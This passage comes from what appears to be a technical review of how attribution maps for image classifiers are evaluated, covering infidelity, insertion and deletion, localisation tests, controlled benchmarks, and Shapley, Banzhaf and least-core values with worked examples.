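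Across image, audio and brain-signal data, the adversarial pixels usually came closer to this ideal than the alternatives. For images, however, they had no advantage over zeros on this measure. The gap for a random map was 0.000 with adversarial pixels, −0.001 with zeros and 0.022 with values interpolated from the surroundings. But zeros cause a large loss whatever order the pixels are replaced in. Even with a random map, the average loss was 76 per cent of the loss from replacing everything, compared with 53 per cent with adversarial pixels.

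The replacement also affected which methods looked best. One of the methods, Grad-CAM, makes a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer. When the highest-scored pixels were replaced first, integrated gradients caused a larger relative loss than Grad-CAM with zeros as the replacement (0.84 against 0.76), but a smaller one with adversarial pixels (0.67 against 0.72). These differences are about as large as the variation between datasets and networks, so they are suggestive at best.

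Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether removing the highest-scored pixels first ranked the methods in the same order as removing the lowest-scored first. On ImageNet, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 to 0.82 when the removed pixels were replaced by interpolation, 0.49 to 0.61 when they were replaced with adversarial values, and negative when they were replaced with zeros. The case for adversarial pixels over interpolation is therefore weak for ordinary photographs. Adversarial pixels mislead the network as well as removing evidence, and the network may not have relied on the regions where it is easiest to mislead.

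#### Retraining the network

A more drastic remedy, called Remove And Retrain, deletes the highest-scored pixels from the training pictures and retrains the network so that it gets used to the gaps. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it no longer tests the original network. If the dog's head were deleted from every dog picture, a retrained classifier could learn to rely on the body and do just as well. The test would then suggest that the head didn't matter, although the original classifier gives it 8 of the 12 points. The retrained network can also learn from the shape and position of the gaps. Retraining can show whether useful information remains in the data, but an attribution map is meant to explain the original network.

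### Reaching the same output by another route

Infidelity, insertion and deletion would still compare only outputs even if every altered picture looked normal. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested whether a map can score very well on output-based measures while the network reaches those outputs through different internal computation. They searched directly for the map with the best insertion score. For each picture, they found five nested masks that keep between 10 and 90 per cent of the picture and make the class score as high as possible, then averaged the masks to produce the attribution map.

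To look inside the network, they first ran it on the original picture and switched off channels (feature detectors) in its last feature block one at a time. At each step they chose the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, and they stopped when the probability had fallen below half. They then measured the insertion score again with those channels still off. If the score depends on the detectors behind the original prediction, most of it should disappear.

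The table gives averages over 3,000 ImageNet pictures. The constrained search is a version of the method described below.

| Method | VGG16, insertion score | VGG16, share that survives | ResNet-50, insertion score | ResNet-50, share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Constrained search | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
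| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |

The free search had by far the highest insertion scores, but switching off the channels that supported the original prediction left about 80 per cent of its score, compared with around 40 per cent for ordinary methods. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5 per cent for every method, so the drop isn't just a result of damaging the network.

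A second test started from a completely black picture, and the free search still produced the requested class 94.7 per cent of the time on VGG16 and 97.1 per cent on ResNet-50. The masks can fade each pixel gradually into a background colour, so they can form patterns that the network recognises. The maps also looked fragmented, and their deletion scores were worse than those of most ordinary methods.

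The constrained search blocks any step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original picture. The constraint cut the success rate on black pictures to 0.1 per cent, and the search's insertion scores were still higher than Grad-CAM's.

The internal test is also limited because it depends on the layer examined and on setting channels to zero, which can create unusual internal states. On the transformer DeiT, a version of the test that masks patches instead of channels did not distinguish the free search from two established methods. Zhang and McMillan present the surviving share as a way to rank methods and give no threshold for an acceptable map.

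Infidelity is harder to exploit in this way because its perturbation distribution is set before the map is fitted, so the fitting process cannot select pictures that happen to excite the network. But the fit still records only the network's score, not which detectors produced it. When a coin flip removes the dog's head and leaves its body, the network may keep its score high through detectors that played no part in the original prediction.

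### What complete and linear maps cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that better sampling cannot remove. It covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. For any reasonably rich class of models, including neural networks, the maps these methods produce can be no better than random guessing at answering certain questions about the model, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. In the worst case, a test based on the map detects a real effect no more often than it raises a false alarm.

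The theorem limits what one can infer from the maps of methods with both properties. Such methods exist, so Sarpong and Commey's summary that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements is misleading.

A pixel's attribution score for being replaced with black doesn't show how the model responds to a small change in that pixel. Suppose a model takes one pixel as input, and its output rises steadily from 0 to 12 as the pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1. A second model's output also starts at 0 and ends at 12, but it rises to 15 at a brightness of 0.9 before falling. With black as the replacement, completeness gives the pixel a score of 12 in both models. But darkening the pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers the first model's output by 1.2 and raises the second's by 3.

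The same result holds for large networks because the attribution methods are linear. The difference between the two models is a function of one pixel that equals zero at both ends. Adding this function to a network's output adds the function's map to the network's map. For Shapley values and integrated gradients, the added map is zero everywhere, so the attribution stays the same while the network's response to slight darkening changes completely. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that trained networks usually behave this way.

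Banzhaf values are linear but not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. It also does not cover the lowest-infidelity map for coin-flip removals, which isn't complete either, but it does cover the version of that map that is constrained to be complete.

Banzhaf values fall outside the theorem, but the same construction works on them. They depend only on images in which each pixel is either intact or fully replaced, and the added function is zero on all of these images. Adding it therefore changes neither the Banzhaf map nor its infidelity under any perturbation distribution that only removes pixels completely. A distribution that included slight darkening would reveal the added function's effect.

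Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about the model and then testing that directly. For the two single-pixel models, this means darkening the pixel to 0.9 and running each model once more.

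## Testing maps against labelled objects

Localisation tests compare an attribution map with a person's marking of where an object is, whereas infidelity, insertion and deletion compare it with the classifier's output. The person outlines the object, such as a dog, or draws a box around it, and the map does well if its high scores fall inside. These tests need no altered pictures, and large collections of labelled photographs already exist. But they only measure whether the map agrees with a person about where the dog is, and the classifier may rely on something else.

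### Four measures on one grid

Suppose the dog picture is a 3 by 3 grid of patches. The head (A) is at the top, and the two halves of the body (B and C) are in the row below. The bottom right patch (L) shows a lead lying on the grass, and a visible lead adds 4 points to the dog score whatever else is visible. The other five patches show only grass and have no effect. The Banzhaf values are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
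|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 9 (A) | 0 |
| Centre | 3 (B) | 3 (C) | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 4 (L) |

The outline of the dog covers A, B and C. The smallest box around the dog also includes the empty patch at the top left.

In the pointing game, a method's score is the share of pictures in which the map's highest value falls on the object. Here it falls on the head, so the picture counts as a hit.

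The energy pointing game measures how much of the positive attribution lies on the object:

share inside = Σ max(φᵢ, 0) over the object / Σ max(φᵢ, 0) over the whole picture

For this map it is 15/19, or 0.79.

A third measure turns the map into a region T by keeping every patch above some threshold, then divides its overlap with the object O by the area the two cover together:

intersection over union = |O ∩ T| / |O ∪ T|

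With a threshold of 30 per cent of the highest score, which is 2.7 here, T contains A, B, C and L. The result is 3/4.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) use bounding box accuracy in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*. For a box of m pixels, this is the fraction of the m highest-scored pixels that lie inside the box. The dog's box contains four patches. The four highest-scored patches are A, L, B and C, and three of them are inside the box, so the accuracy is again 3/4.

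The map loses points on three of the four measures because it marks the lead as important, even though the lead does raise the classifier's dog score.

### Constants, negative scores and object size

When a coin flip decides whether each patch is removed, the lowest-infidelity map here is the Banzhaf map with 0.6 subtracted from every patch. The RISE map is half the Banzhaf map with the average score, 9.5, added to every patch. All three maps rank the patches identically, but only two of the measures give them the same result.

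| Map | Pointing game | Positive share inside | Share inside, absolute values | Overlap at 30% of the maximum | Top four patches in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf values | hit | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest-infidelity map | hit | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| RISE | hit | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Adding a large positive constant pulls the positive share towards the fraction of the picture that the object covers, which is 1/3 here. A negative constant can move the share away from that fraction. For example, subtracting 4 from every Banzhaf value leaves only the head above zero, which raises the share to its maximum of 1. The overlap for the lowest-infidelity map is low because B and C, at 2.4, fall just below the threshold of 2.52, while the lead stays above it.

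The constant matters even on a fine grid, where it is small for each patch. In the earlier 49-patch dog picture without a lead, each of the 46 background patches scored −0.12. Their absolute values add up to 5.5, against 14.6 for the dog, so the share of absolute attribution inside the object is 0.73. For the Banzhaf map of the same picture, the share is 1. A comparison of infidelity minimisers should therefore use maps fitted with an intercept, or a measure that depends only on rank.

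Taking absolute values of the scores is common. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does so before all its localisation measures, including the pointing game, so a patch with strong evidence against the class can count as a hit. Squaring the scores also removes their signs and gives large scores more weight. With squared scores, the dog's Banzhaf map would get 99/115, or 0.86. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, applies this squared measure to reconstructions of the input picture instead of attribution maps. The parts built from positive and negative class weights each keep much of the background, but their sum concentrates on the object because the backgrounds partly cancel. The way a method combines positive and negative contributions can therefore change its localisation, separately from the choice of measure.

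A map is more likely to highlight a large object by chance. If an object covers a given share of the image, a random map will on average place that share of its attribution inside the object. The same share of its top-ranked pixels will fall there on average, and its highest point will fall there with that probability. This is presumably why Deng and colleagues used only images in which the bounding box covered less than 33 per cent of the area.

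Small objects cause a different problem for measures with a fixed cut-off. *Playing the Network Backward* calculates the fraction of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels that lie on the object, so an object of 500 pixels cannot score above 0.5. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* measures overlap using only the top fifth of the map. An object that fills 2 per cent of the picture can therefore score at most 0.1, and one that fills 80 per cent at most 0.25.

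### When hundreds of pixels tie for first place

A map with one score per patch has no single highest pixel, so the pointing game needs a rule for ties. Quantus, a software package for evaluating attribution maps, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. Under this rule, a map with the same score everywhere gets a hit on every picture. The occlusion map of the original dog picture therefore counts as a hit, because all its patches score zero.

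*Playing the Network Backward* measures how much this rule matters. It used three networks and 565 test pictures from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-accurate object outlines. LIME and KernelSHAP divided each picture into about 80 superpixels, and the highest-scoring superpixel typically contained more than 1,000 pixels.

The study scored each map in three ways. The first used the Quantus rule. The second was the probability that a randomly chosen tied pixel lies on the object. The third averaged every map over the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel cells before playing the game. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

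| Method | Median number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel counts | One pixel drawn | Same 16-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

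Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. LRP-γ gives positive contributions extra weight, and AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers. TIBAV, another method for transformers, produces one number per 16 by 16 pixel patch.

Under the usual rule, KernelSHAP and LIME take the top two places. With one pixel drawn, KernelSHAP drops behind both LRP methods, and LIME drops behind even SmoothGrad. They drop because a winning superpixel that touches the object can lie partly outside it. Dividing the second result by the first shows that, on average, 77 per cent of such a superpixel lay on the object for LIME and 87 per cent for KernelSHAP.

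Drawing one pixel arguably penalises superpixels too much, since a user sees the whole highlighted region. The common grid is a fairer compromise. TIBAV scores the same on the grid as under the usual rule because its patches already match the grid, so a cell that only touches the object evidently still counts as a hit. But on the grid all methods get this benefit, and averaging prevents a single stray pixel from determining the result for the finer maps. KernelSHAP still does well on the grid, at 0.903, but LRP-γ is clearly ahead.

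Scores on the other two networks also drop with one pixel drawn. On VGG-16, LIME fell from 0.972 to 0.826, still close to the best method's 0.832. On ResNet-50, KernelSHAP fell from 0.965 to 0.825. On the common grid it reached 0.912, compared with 0.959 for Grad-CAM.

KernelSHAP and LIME differed in more than their weights, so the gap between them doesn't show that Shapley weights locate objects better than LIME's. KernelSHAP ran the classifier about 2,200 times per picture, and LIME ran it 1,000 times. KernelSHAP also filled removed superpixels with the picture's average colour, while LIME filled each one with its own average colour.

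Ties also affect the top-1,000 measure. In about half the pictures, KernelSHAP's highest-scoring superpixel has more than 1,000 pixels. The top 1,000 pixels then all come from that superpixel, and which ones count depends on how the software orders equal scores.

### Maps that never consult the model

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map that always highlights the middle will often cover it. A localisation score therefore means little without such a map's score for comparison.

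*Explaining AI-Image Detection* makes this comparison for classifiers that judge whether a product photograph is AI-made. The labelled objects are regions that an editing tool was asked to change. Three control maps do not use the classifier: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges in the picture. The table gives results for 200 edited photographs. Average precision is calculated by ranking the pixels from highest to lowest score, finding at each edited pixel the fraction of pixels so far that were edited, and averaging these fractions. The last column gives the drop in the classifier's score when the highest-ranked regions are blurred first, minus the drop for the random map.

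| Map | Pointing game | Positive share inside | Average precision | Removal, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.170 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.216 | 0.462 | +0.037 |
| Edges | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.380 | +0.015 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.287 | 0.256 | +0.176 |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.226 | 0.466 | +0.155 |
| Attention rollout | 0.420 | 0.195 | 0.360 | +0.159 |
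| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.180 | +0.119 |

No attribution method that produced a usable map for every photograph beat the edge map at pointing. RISE scored 0.800, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive scores, so that result means very little. The study's explanation is that the edits tend to be near the centre. This explains the centre map's result better than the edge map's. The edge map may have benefited from the sharp outlines of inserted objects.

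The centre map's advantage depends on the size of the edit, because a very large edit almost has to cover the centre. On the eight photographs with the largest edits, the map's average precision was 0.925, against 0.743 for the region ensemble, the study's own combination of three methods. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the ensemble scored higher, at 0.336 against 0.290.

The removal column gives a different ranking. The centre and edge maps did no better than random noise, within the margin of error. Occlusion did much better, but its average precision was far below the centre map's. One of the study's other methods passed the removal test with an average precision of 0.138, which is lower than random noise scored. Removal has its own bias here, because the test uses blurring, and this version of occlusion also makes its maps by blurring.

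Some misses come from the labels, because a map loses points when it correctly highlights a change just outside the labelled region. For one of the three editing tools, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the region it was meant to change. For the other two, the figure was around 1 per cent or less.

Others come from the classifier, which recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as AI-made. For the maps alone, average precision is 0.466 for the ensemble and 0.462 for the centre map. Counting every unrecognised photograph as zero, to measure the whole system, lowers these figures to 0.200 and 0.175.

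A mistake in the evaluation code had an effect of similar size. The classifier receives only a square crop of each photograph, but the code stretched the maps over the whole photograph. In a run on 368 edits with an earlier classifier, placing the maps correctly raised the ensemble's pointing score from 0.364 to 0.530.

### Whether low infidelity goes with good localisation

In the same study's infidelity test, as mentioned earlier, the control maps did better than three gradient methods: integrated gradients (3.31), Grad-CAM (2.14) and its variant Grad-CAM++ (1.22). (The study calls the controls constant, although the edge map changes with the picture.)

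The missing intercept may partly explain why random noise could predict a classifier's output better than integrated gradients. Each removal covered a fifth of the picture, so a map with evenly spread positive scores predicts roughly the same fall every time. This study rescaled each map by its best-fitting constant, which brings that prediction close to the average fall. Suppose two equally likely removals lower the score by 1 and 3. An evenly spread map can predict 2 for both, with an infidelity of 1. A map whose positive and negative scores cancel within each removal predicts about 0 at any scale, so its infidelity is about 5, even though it could still be better at telling the two removals apart.

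These controls also show that low infidelity does not guarantee good localisation. Their infidelities are nearly equal, but their pointing scores range from 0.075 to 0.650. The infidelities and pointing scores come from different runs, but this matters little for maps that don't depend on the classifier.

Two studies found a more favourable link between localisation and infidelity, but their evidence is only indirect. In 2020 Deng and colleagues compared six attribution methods by expanding the classifier's score as a Taylor series, a sum of terms that each involve one or more pixels. They proposed three principles: the series should approximate the score well, each term should be assigned to the pixels involved in it, and the replacement for a pixel should not favour particular pixel values. Methods that followed more of these principles tended to have lower infidelity and higher bounding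 box accuracy.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extended the comparison and replaced the third principle with complete allocation, meaning that the shares of each term must add up to the whole term. The original dog picture shows how this works. Its score is

12A + 12BC − 12ABC

where each letter is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not. The Shapley value splits each term equally among its patches, which gives 12 − 4 = 8 for A and 6 − 4 = 2 for B and for C. Occlusion gives every patch the whole of each term it belongs to. A then gets 12 − 12 = 0, and so do B and C, which is the row of zeros again. The Banzhaf value gives each patch a quarter of the last term, so it allocates only 9 of those 12 points and fails the principle too.

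Methods that met all three of the new principles usually had lower infidelity, and they located objects slightly better on average. But both studies measured infidelity on small networks trained on handwritten digits, and box accuracy on larger networks trained on ImageNet. They then compared each measure with the number of principles met, not with the other measure. Two quantities can both correlate with a third and still be unrelated. If the correlations with the third are r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the first two can be as low as

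r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With r₁ and r₂ both equal to 0.7, this is −0.02.

The number of principles a method meets is also an unreliable measure. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a replacement image back through the network, met one principle in 2020 and all three in 2023, because the principles and their interpretation had changed. Complete allocation doesn't generally minimise infidelity, since the lowest-infidelity map for coin-flip removals does not add up to the full score. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method can do well on infidelity without meeting all their principles.

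*Playing the Network Backward* offers a more controlled comparison, although it measures deletion instead of infidelity. Its method, the Routing Game, treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose paths, and one setting controls how strongly the map concentrates on the main paths. One version was chosen for its localisation results and another for its deletion results, using 50 separate images, and both were then tested on ViT-B/16. The deletion score covers only the first 20 per cent of pixels, and lower is better.

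| Method | Share inside object, absolute values | Top 1,000 pixels on object | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game, chosen for localisation | 0.711 | 0.788 | 7.48 |
| Routing Game, chosen for deletion | 0.549 | 0.741 | 6.78 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.809 | 6.43 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.816 | 6.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.823 | 7.50 |

With the same network and pictures, concentrating the map raised the share inside the object but worsened the deletion result. AttnLRP led on deletion but not on the share inside the object. Results were similar on Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs, where the localisation version again led on the share inside the object and the LRP methods led on deletion.

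AttnLRP places more of its top 1,000 pixels on the object than the localisation version does, even though a smaller share of its total score falls inside the object. The lower share must therefore come mostly from weaker scores spread over the background. A localisation test cannot show whether those scores are noise or real evidence.

### Two readings of a miss

When a map highlights the background, either the map is wrong or the classifier used the background. Either can happen with the picture of the dog and the lead.

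Occlusion gives the lead 4 points and every other patch 0, because the dog's head and body are redundant. The highest point is on the lead, so the map misses. Covering the whole dog lowers the score by 12, compared with 4 for the lead, so the map is misleading when a reader might conclude from it that the classifier ignores the dog.

The Banzhaf map also gives the lead 4 points, and localisation tests wrongly mark it down for this. In the lowest-infidelity map, the lead scores 3.4. Changing that score to −0.6, the same as the grass, raises the positive share inside the dog from 0.80 to 1, so the map matches the outline better. But it also raises the infidelity from 9.9 to 17.9, so the map describes the classifier less accurately.

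For a real picture, one can run the classifier once with the whole object covered and once with everything else covered. If the score stays high without the object, the classifier can rely on the background alone. This check has the usual problems with replacements. In addition, painting out a dog along its outline leaves its shape visible, which may still affect the score.

A hit is also ambiguous, because the map may be following the classifier or simply the contents of the picture. *Playing the Network Backward* randomised all the weights of a ViT-B/16 and found that maps from the standard version of the Routing Game still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring signs. Some of the structure in these maps therefore cannot come from what the network learned.

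Localisation scores also change with the network. The plain gradient's pointing score was 0.361 on ViT-B/16, 0.556 on ResNet-50 and 0.738 on VGG-16. The method and the pictures were the same, so the networks could be using different parts of the picture, or their gradients could differ in how well they reflect the parts used.

In user tests reported in *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) found that attribution maps were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but gave little help in complex ones. Here too, the model or the map could be at fault. Fel considered that the models might not reason as people do, and that the maps might show where a model finds its evidence but not what it finds there. To pursue the first explanation, he trained models to match human explanations as well as the correct labels, and their accuracy improved. Such training could raise a map's localisation score even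 if the attribution method stayed the same, because the classifier would rely more on the object.

Choosing an attribution method by its localisation score carries the opposite risk. If a classifier depends on the lead, the method that leaves the lead out will score best, and it will hide a problem that a user might want to find. Telling the two readings apart reliably requires knowing what the classifier uses, so some researchers deliberately add the evidence to the images.

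## Testing maps where the true evidence is known

If a researcher controls which parts of a picture can affect the classifier, a map that highlights any other part is wrong. Without that control, a map that highlights the background instead of the object may still be correct, because the classifier may have used the background.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appeared on the same mix of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class, and the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers therefore count any credit a map gives to the background as an error. This is reasonable but not certain to be right, because a network can react to a background that doesn't help it classify the image.

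Controlled pictures also don't show which part of the intended evidence a network has learned to use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. It classified both correctly, even with only the edge objects left. With only the central objects, its accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing, so marking both objects as the true evidence would have been a mistake. The bird, frog and caption study avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on each half separately. A stronger guarantee requires controlling the network as well as the pictures.

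### Grids of several pictures

The ordinary grid test joins four pictures of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, makes an attribution map for one of those classes and measures how much of the positive attribution lies in that class's cell. A map that spreads attribution evenly over the grid scores 1/4. The test uses only pictures that the network classifies with at least 99 per cent confidence, which is meant to ensure that no cell contains evidence for another cell's class.

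Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, show that this can fail. The network processes the whole grid and pools the results from all positions into one score per class, so every cell can affect every score. In one of their grids, two cells contain dogs of different breeds, and the second dog's features influence the score for the first dog's breed. A map that highlights both dogs loses points even though it may be right.

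Their stricter test, DiFull, passes each picture through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification step, so nothing outside a cell can affect that cell's score. Painting the other cells black would not guarantee this. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), points out that a black region can still influence the network through its shape and position. DiFull also places the same class in two opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class, even when the network cannot use it.

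Gradient-based methods did badly on the ordinary grid when applied to the input pixels. Positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. The same methods were almost perfect on the disconnected grid, but only because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot measure the quality of the map within the correct cell, so even pure noise confined to that cell would get a perfect score.

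Occlusion also did well on the disconnected grid, since covering a disconnected cell cannot change the score. RISE did poorly on both grids. Rao and colleagues blame its random masks, which give equal credit to any pixels that share a mask. RISE also adds the average score to every patch, which would put attribution in the wrong cells even with unlimited masks. Suppose the three-patch dog picture fills one cell and the other three cells contain nine disconnected patches. RISE gives the dog's patches 12, 9 and 9, and every disconnected patch 7.5, so only 31 per cent of the attribution is in the correct cell, compared with 100 per cent for the Banzhaf values.

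The lowest-infidelity map for coin-flip removals would give each disconnected patch −0.46, because the fit has no intercept. These negative values are also errors, but they would not affect the grid score, which leaves out negative numbers.

Grad-CAM was good at locating the correct cell on the ordinary grid but did worse on the disconnected one, where it highlighted both pictures of the repeated class. It also has an easier task than most methods, because it normally explains only the steps after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients at that layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid.

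The extended study repeated the tests on deeper networks, with similar results. It also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well at every layer with suitable settings, though its results depended heavily on those settings. Rao and colleagues note that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make this method assign credit to disconnected cells.

### Networks set by hand

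Zhang and colleagues remove the uncertainty about training by choosing every weight themselves. Their main network counts coloured pixels. Each picture has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the correct class is the colour with the most pixels.

The network recognises colours with ordinary neural-network operations. Let ReLU(x) be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers,

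ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

is 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 if not. Subtracting the result for "greater than 5" from the result for "greater than 4" leaves 1 only when x is 5. Three such checks, for red, green and blue, identify one exact colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore counts equally in favour of the class, every pixel of the other three colours counts against it, and the background has no effect.

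The network also has spare channels that respond to any colour outside this list and disturb the counts arbitrarily. They imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar pictures. Black triggers these channels, but the background does not, even though its RGB values of (20, 20, 20) make it look almost black.

Zhang and colleagues score each map by precision, the share of its attribution that lies on pixels the network uses, and recall, how fully it covers those pixels. A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two is at least 0.5. Occlusion and integrated gradients failed when they replaced pixels with black and passed when they used the background colour. In the failed tests, painting an empty part of the background black changed the output, so the maps assigned attribution to that part, as with the healthy tissue in the brain scan. For a real photograph, nobody knows which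 replacement would be as harmless as the background colour is in these tests.

LIME's result depended on how the image was divided into superpixels, because every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score. LIME failed at the threshold of 0.5 with one segmentation method, passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6 with a second, and passed at both with the newest, the Segment Anything Model.

Knowing the true evidence also lets researchers check insertion and deletion scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each score and by agreement with the truth. With the spare channels active, the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without them, it was 0.42 and 0.61. These figures need caution because the rankings printed in the paper's appendix give −0.36 and −0.19 with the channels and 0.76 and 0.67 without, and because the two cases appear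 to define the truth differently, one by the winning colour alone and the other by all four colours. In both sets of figures, agreement was worse when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours.

A counting network is also an unusually easy case for removal-based methods. Before the softmax, each pixel of the chosen colour adds one to the score, whatever else is visible. With a harmless replacement, the occlusion score, Banzhaf value and Shapley value are therefore equal, and the map's infidelity is zero for any choice of removals. The same applies to the ideal model that Rashid and colleagues use in one test, whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels left visible. Tests on such models can reveal a bad replacement or segmentation, but not how a method handles redundant evidence, which is where the three values differ.

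### Regions cut off from the output

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested a trained network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They modified VGG16 so that its last convolutional layer produces a grid of 14 rows, then permanently set all weights leading out of the lowest nine to zero. Because each remaining row draws on a wide area of the picture, this cuts off only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent. The network still worked as a classifier, with the correct class among its top five predictions 87.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent without the cut.

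The test pictures contain two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the bottom strip, which is hidden from the classifier. Any credit in the strip is therefore an error. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025) reports results for Grad-CAM and several related methods. The measure is the L2 norm of the scores in the strip divided by the L2 norm of the whole map.

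| Method | Pairs of photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Each of these numbers is the square root of the strip's share of the map's squared scores, not the share itself. Grad-CAM's 0.227 therefore corresponds to about 5 per cent of the squared scores. A completely even map would score √0.24, or 0.49, so Grad-CAM puts much less credit in the strip than an even map would, although the correct amount is zero.

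The error arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in each of the network's internal feature maps, then multiplies the whole map by that average. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 at both the top and bottom of the picture, and the gradient is 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both places 5. HiResCAM multiplies the feature's strength at each position by the gradient there, which gives 10 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The averaging also explains why Grad-CAM highlighted the repeated class on the disconnected grid.

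Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't blank, even in a region that cannot affect the output. The proof covers only untrained networks with one layer after the convolution, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

Painting over the strip cannot change the output, so its occlusion score, Banzhaf value and Shapley value are all zero. A least-squares fit can still give the strip credit if the removals always pair part of it with a patch that matters, because the fit then cannot separate the two. Removal also has to apply to the picture itself. Score-CAM masks the picture with feature maps and Ablation-CAM switches feature maps off, but both give each feature map a single weight, and they fail much as Grad-CAM does.

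### The least core

All the tests so far check whether a map gives credit to something irrelevant. Nagarajan and colleagues created a harder case by adding a red marker to pictures of dogs and cats, because the network does use the marker. It can raise the cat score when little of the cat is visible and lower it when the whole cat is visible. They compared Banzhaf and Shapley values with the least core, which is based on the worst case instead of an average.

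In game theory, a group has a reason to leave if it could earn more alone than its members receive. For a picture, let v(S) be the score when only the patches in S are visible, minus the score of the blank picture. The shortfall of S is the amount by which v(S) exceeds the total credit given to its patches. The least core consists of the maps that satisfy completeness and make the largest shortfall as small as possible:

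minimise, over all complete maps φ, the largest value of v(S) − Σ φᵢ

where the sum covers the patches in S. The shortfall is also a prediction error. If a map is complete, it equals the amount by which the map overestimates the fall in score when everything outside S disappears. Infidelity averages the squares of all the errors, while the least core minimises the single worst overestimate.

In the dog picture, the head is worth 12 points on its own, and so is the complete body, but there are only 12 points to share. Giving 6 to each makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, at 6. The head's score is then fixed, but the body's 6 points can be split between its two halves in different ways, so the maps (6, 3, 3), (6, 6, 0) and (6, 0, 6) all belong to the least core. A common rule is to pick the map with the smallest sum of squares, here (6, 3, 3). Under coin-flip removals its infidelity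 is 13.5, compared with 12 for the Shapley values.

Suppose the cat covers two patches that score 12 points together and 0 separately. The marker adds 4 points if any part of the cat is hidden, but lowers the total if the whole cat is visible. The table shows the marker's score when that reduction is 2 points and when it is 6.

| Effect on the whole cat (occlusion score) | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Least core |
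|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| −6 | 1.5 | 0.67 | −1 |

The least core gives the marker a lower score than either average does. In both rows, that score is halfway between the harm done to the whole cat and the 4 points the marker gets alone.

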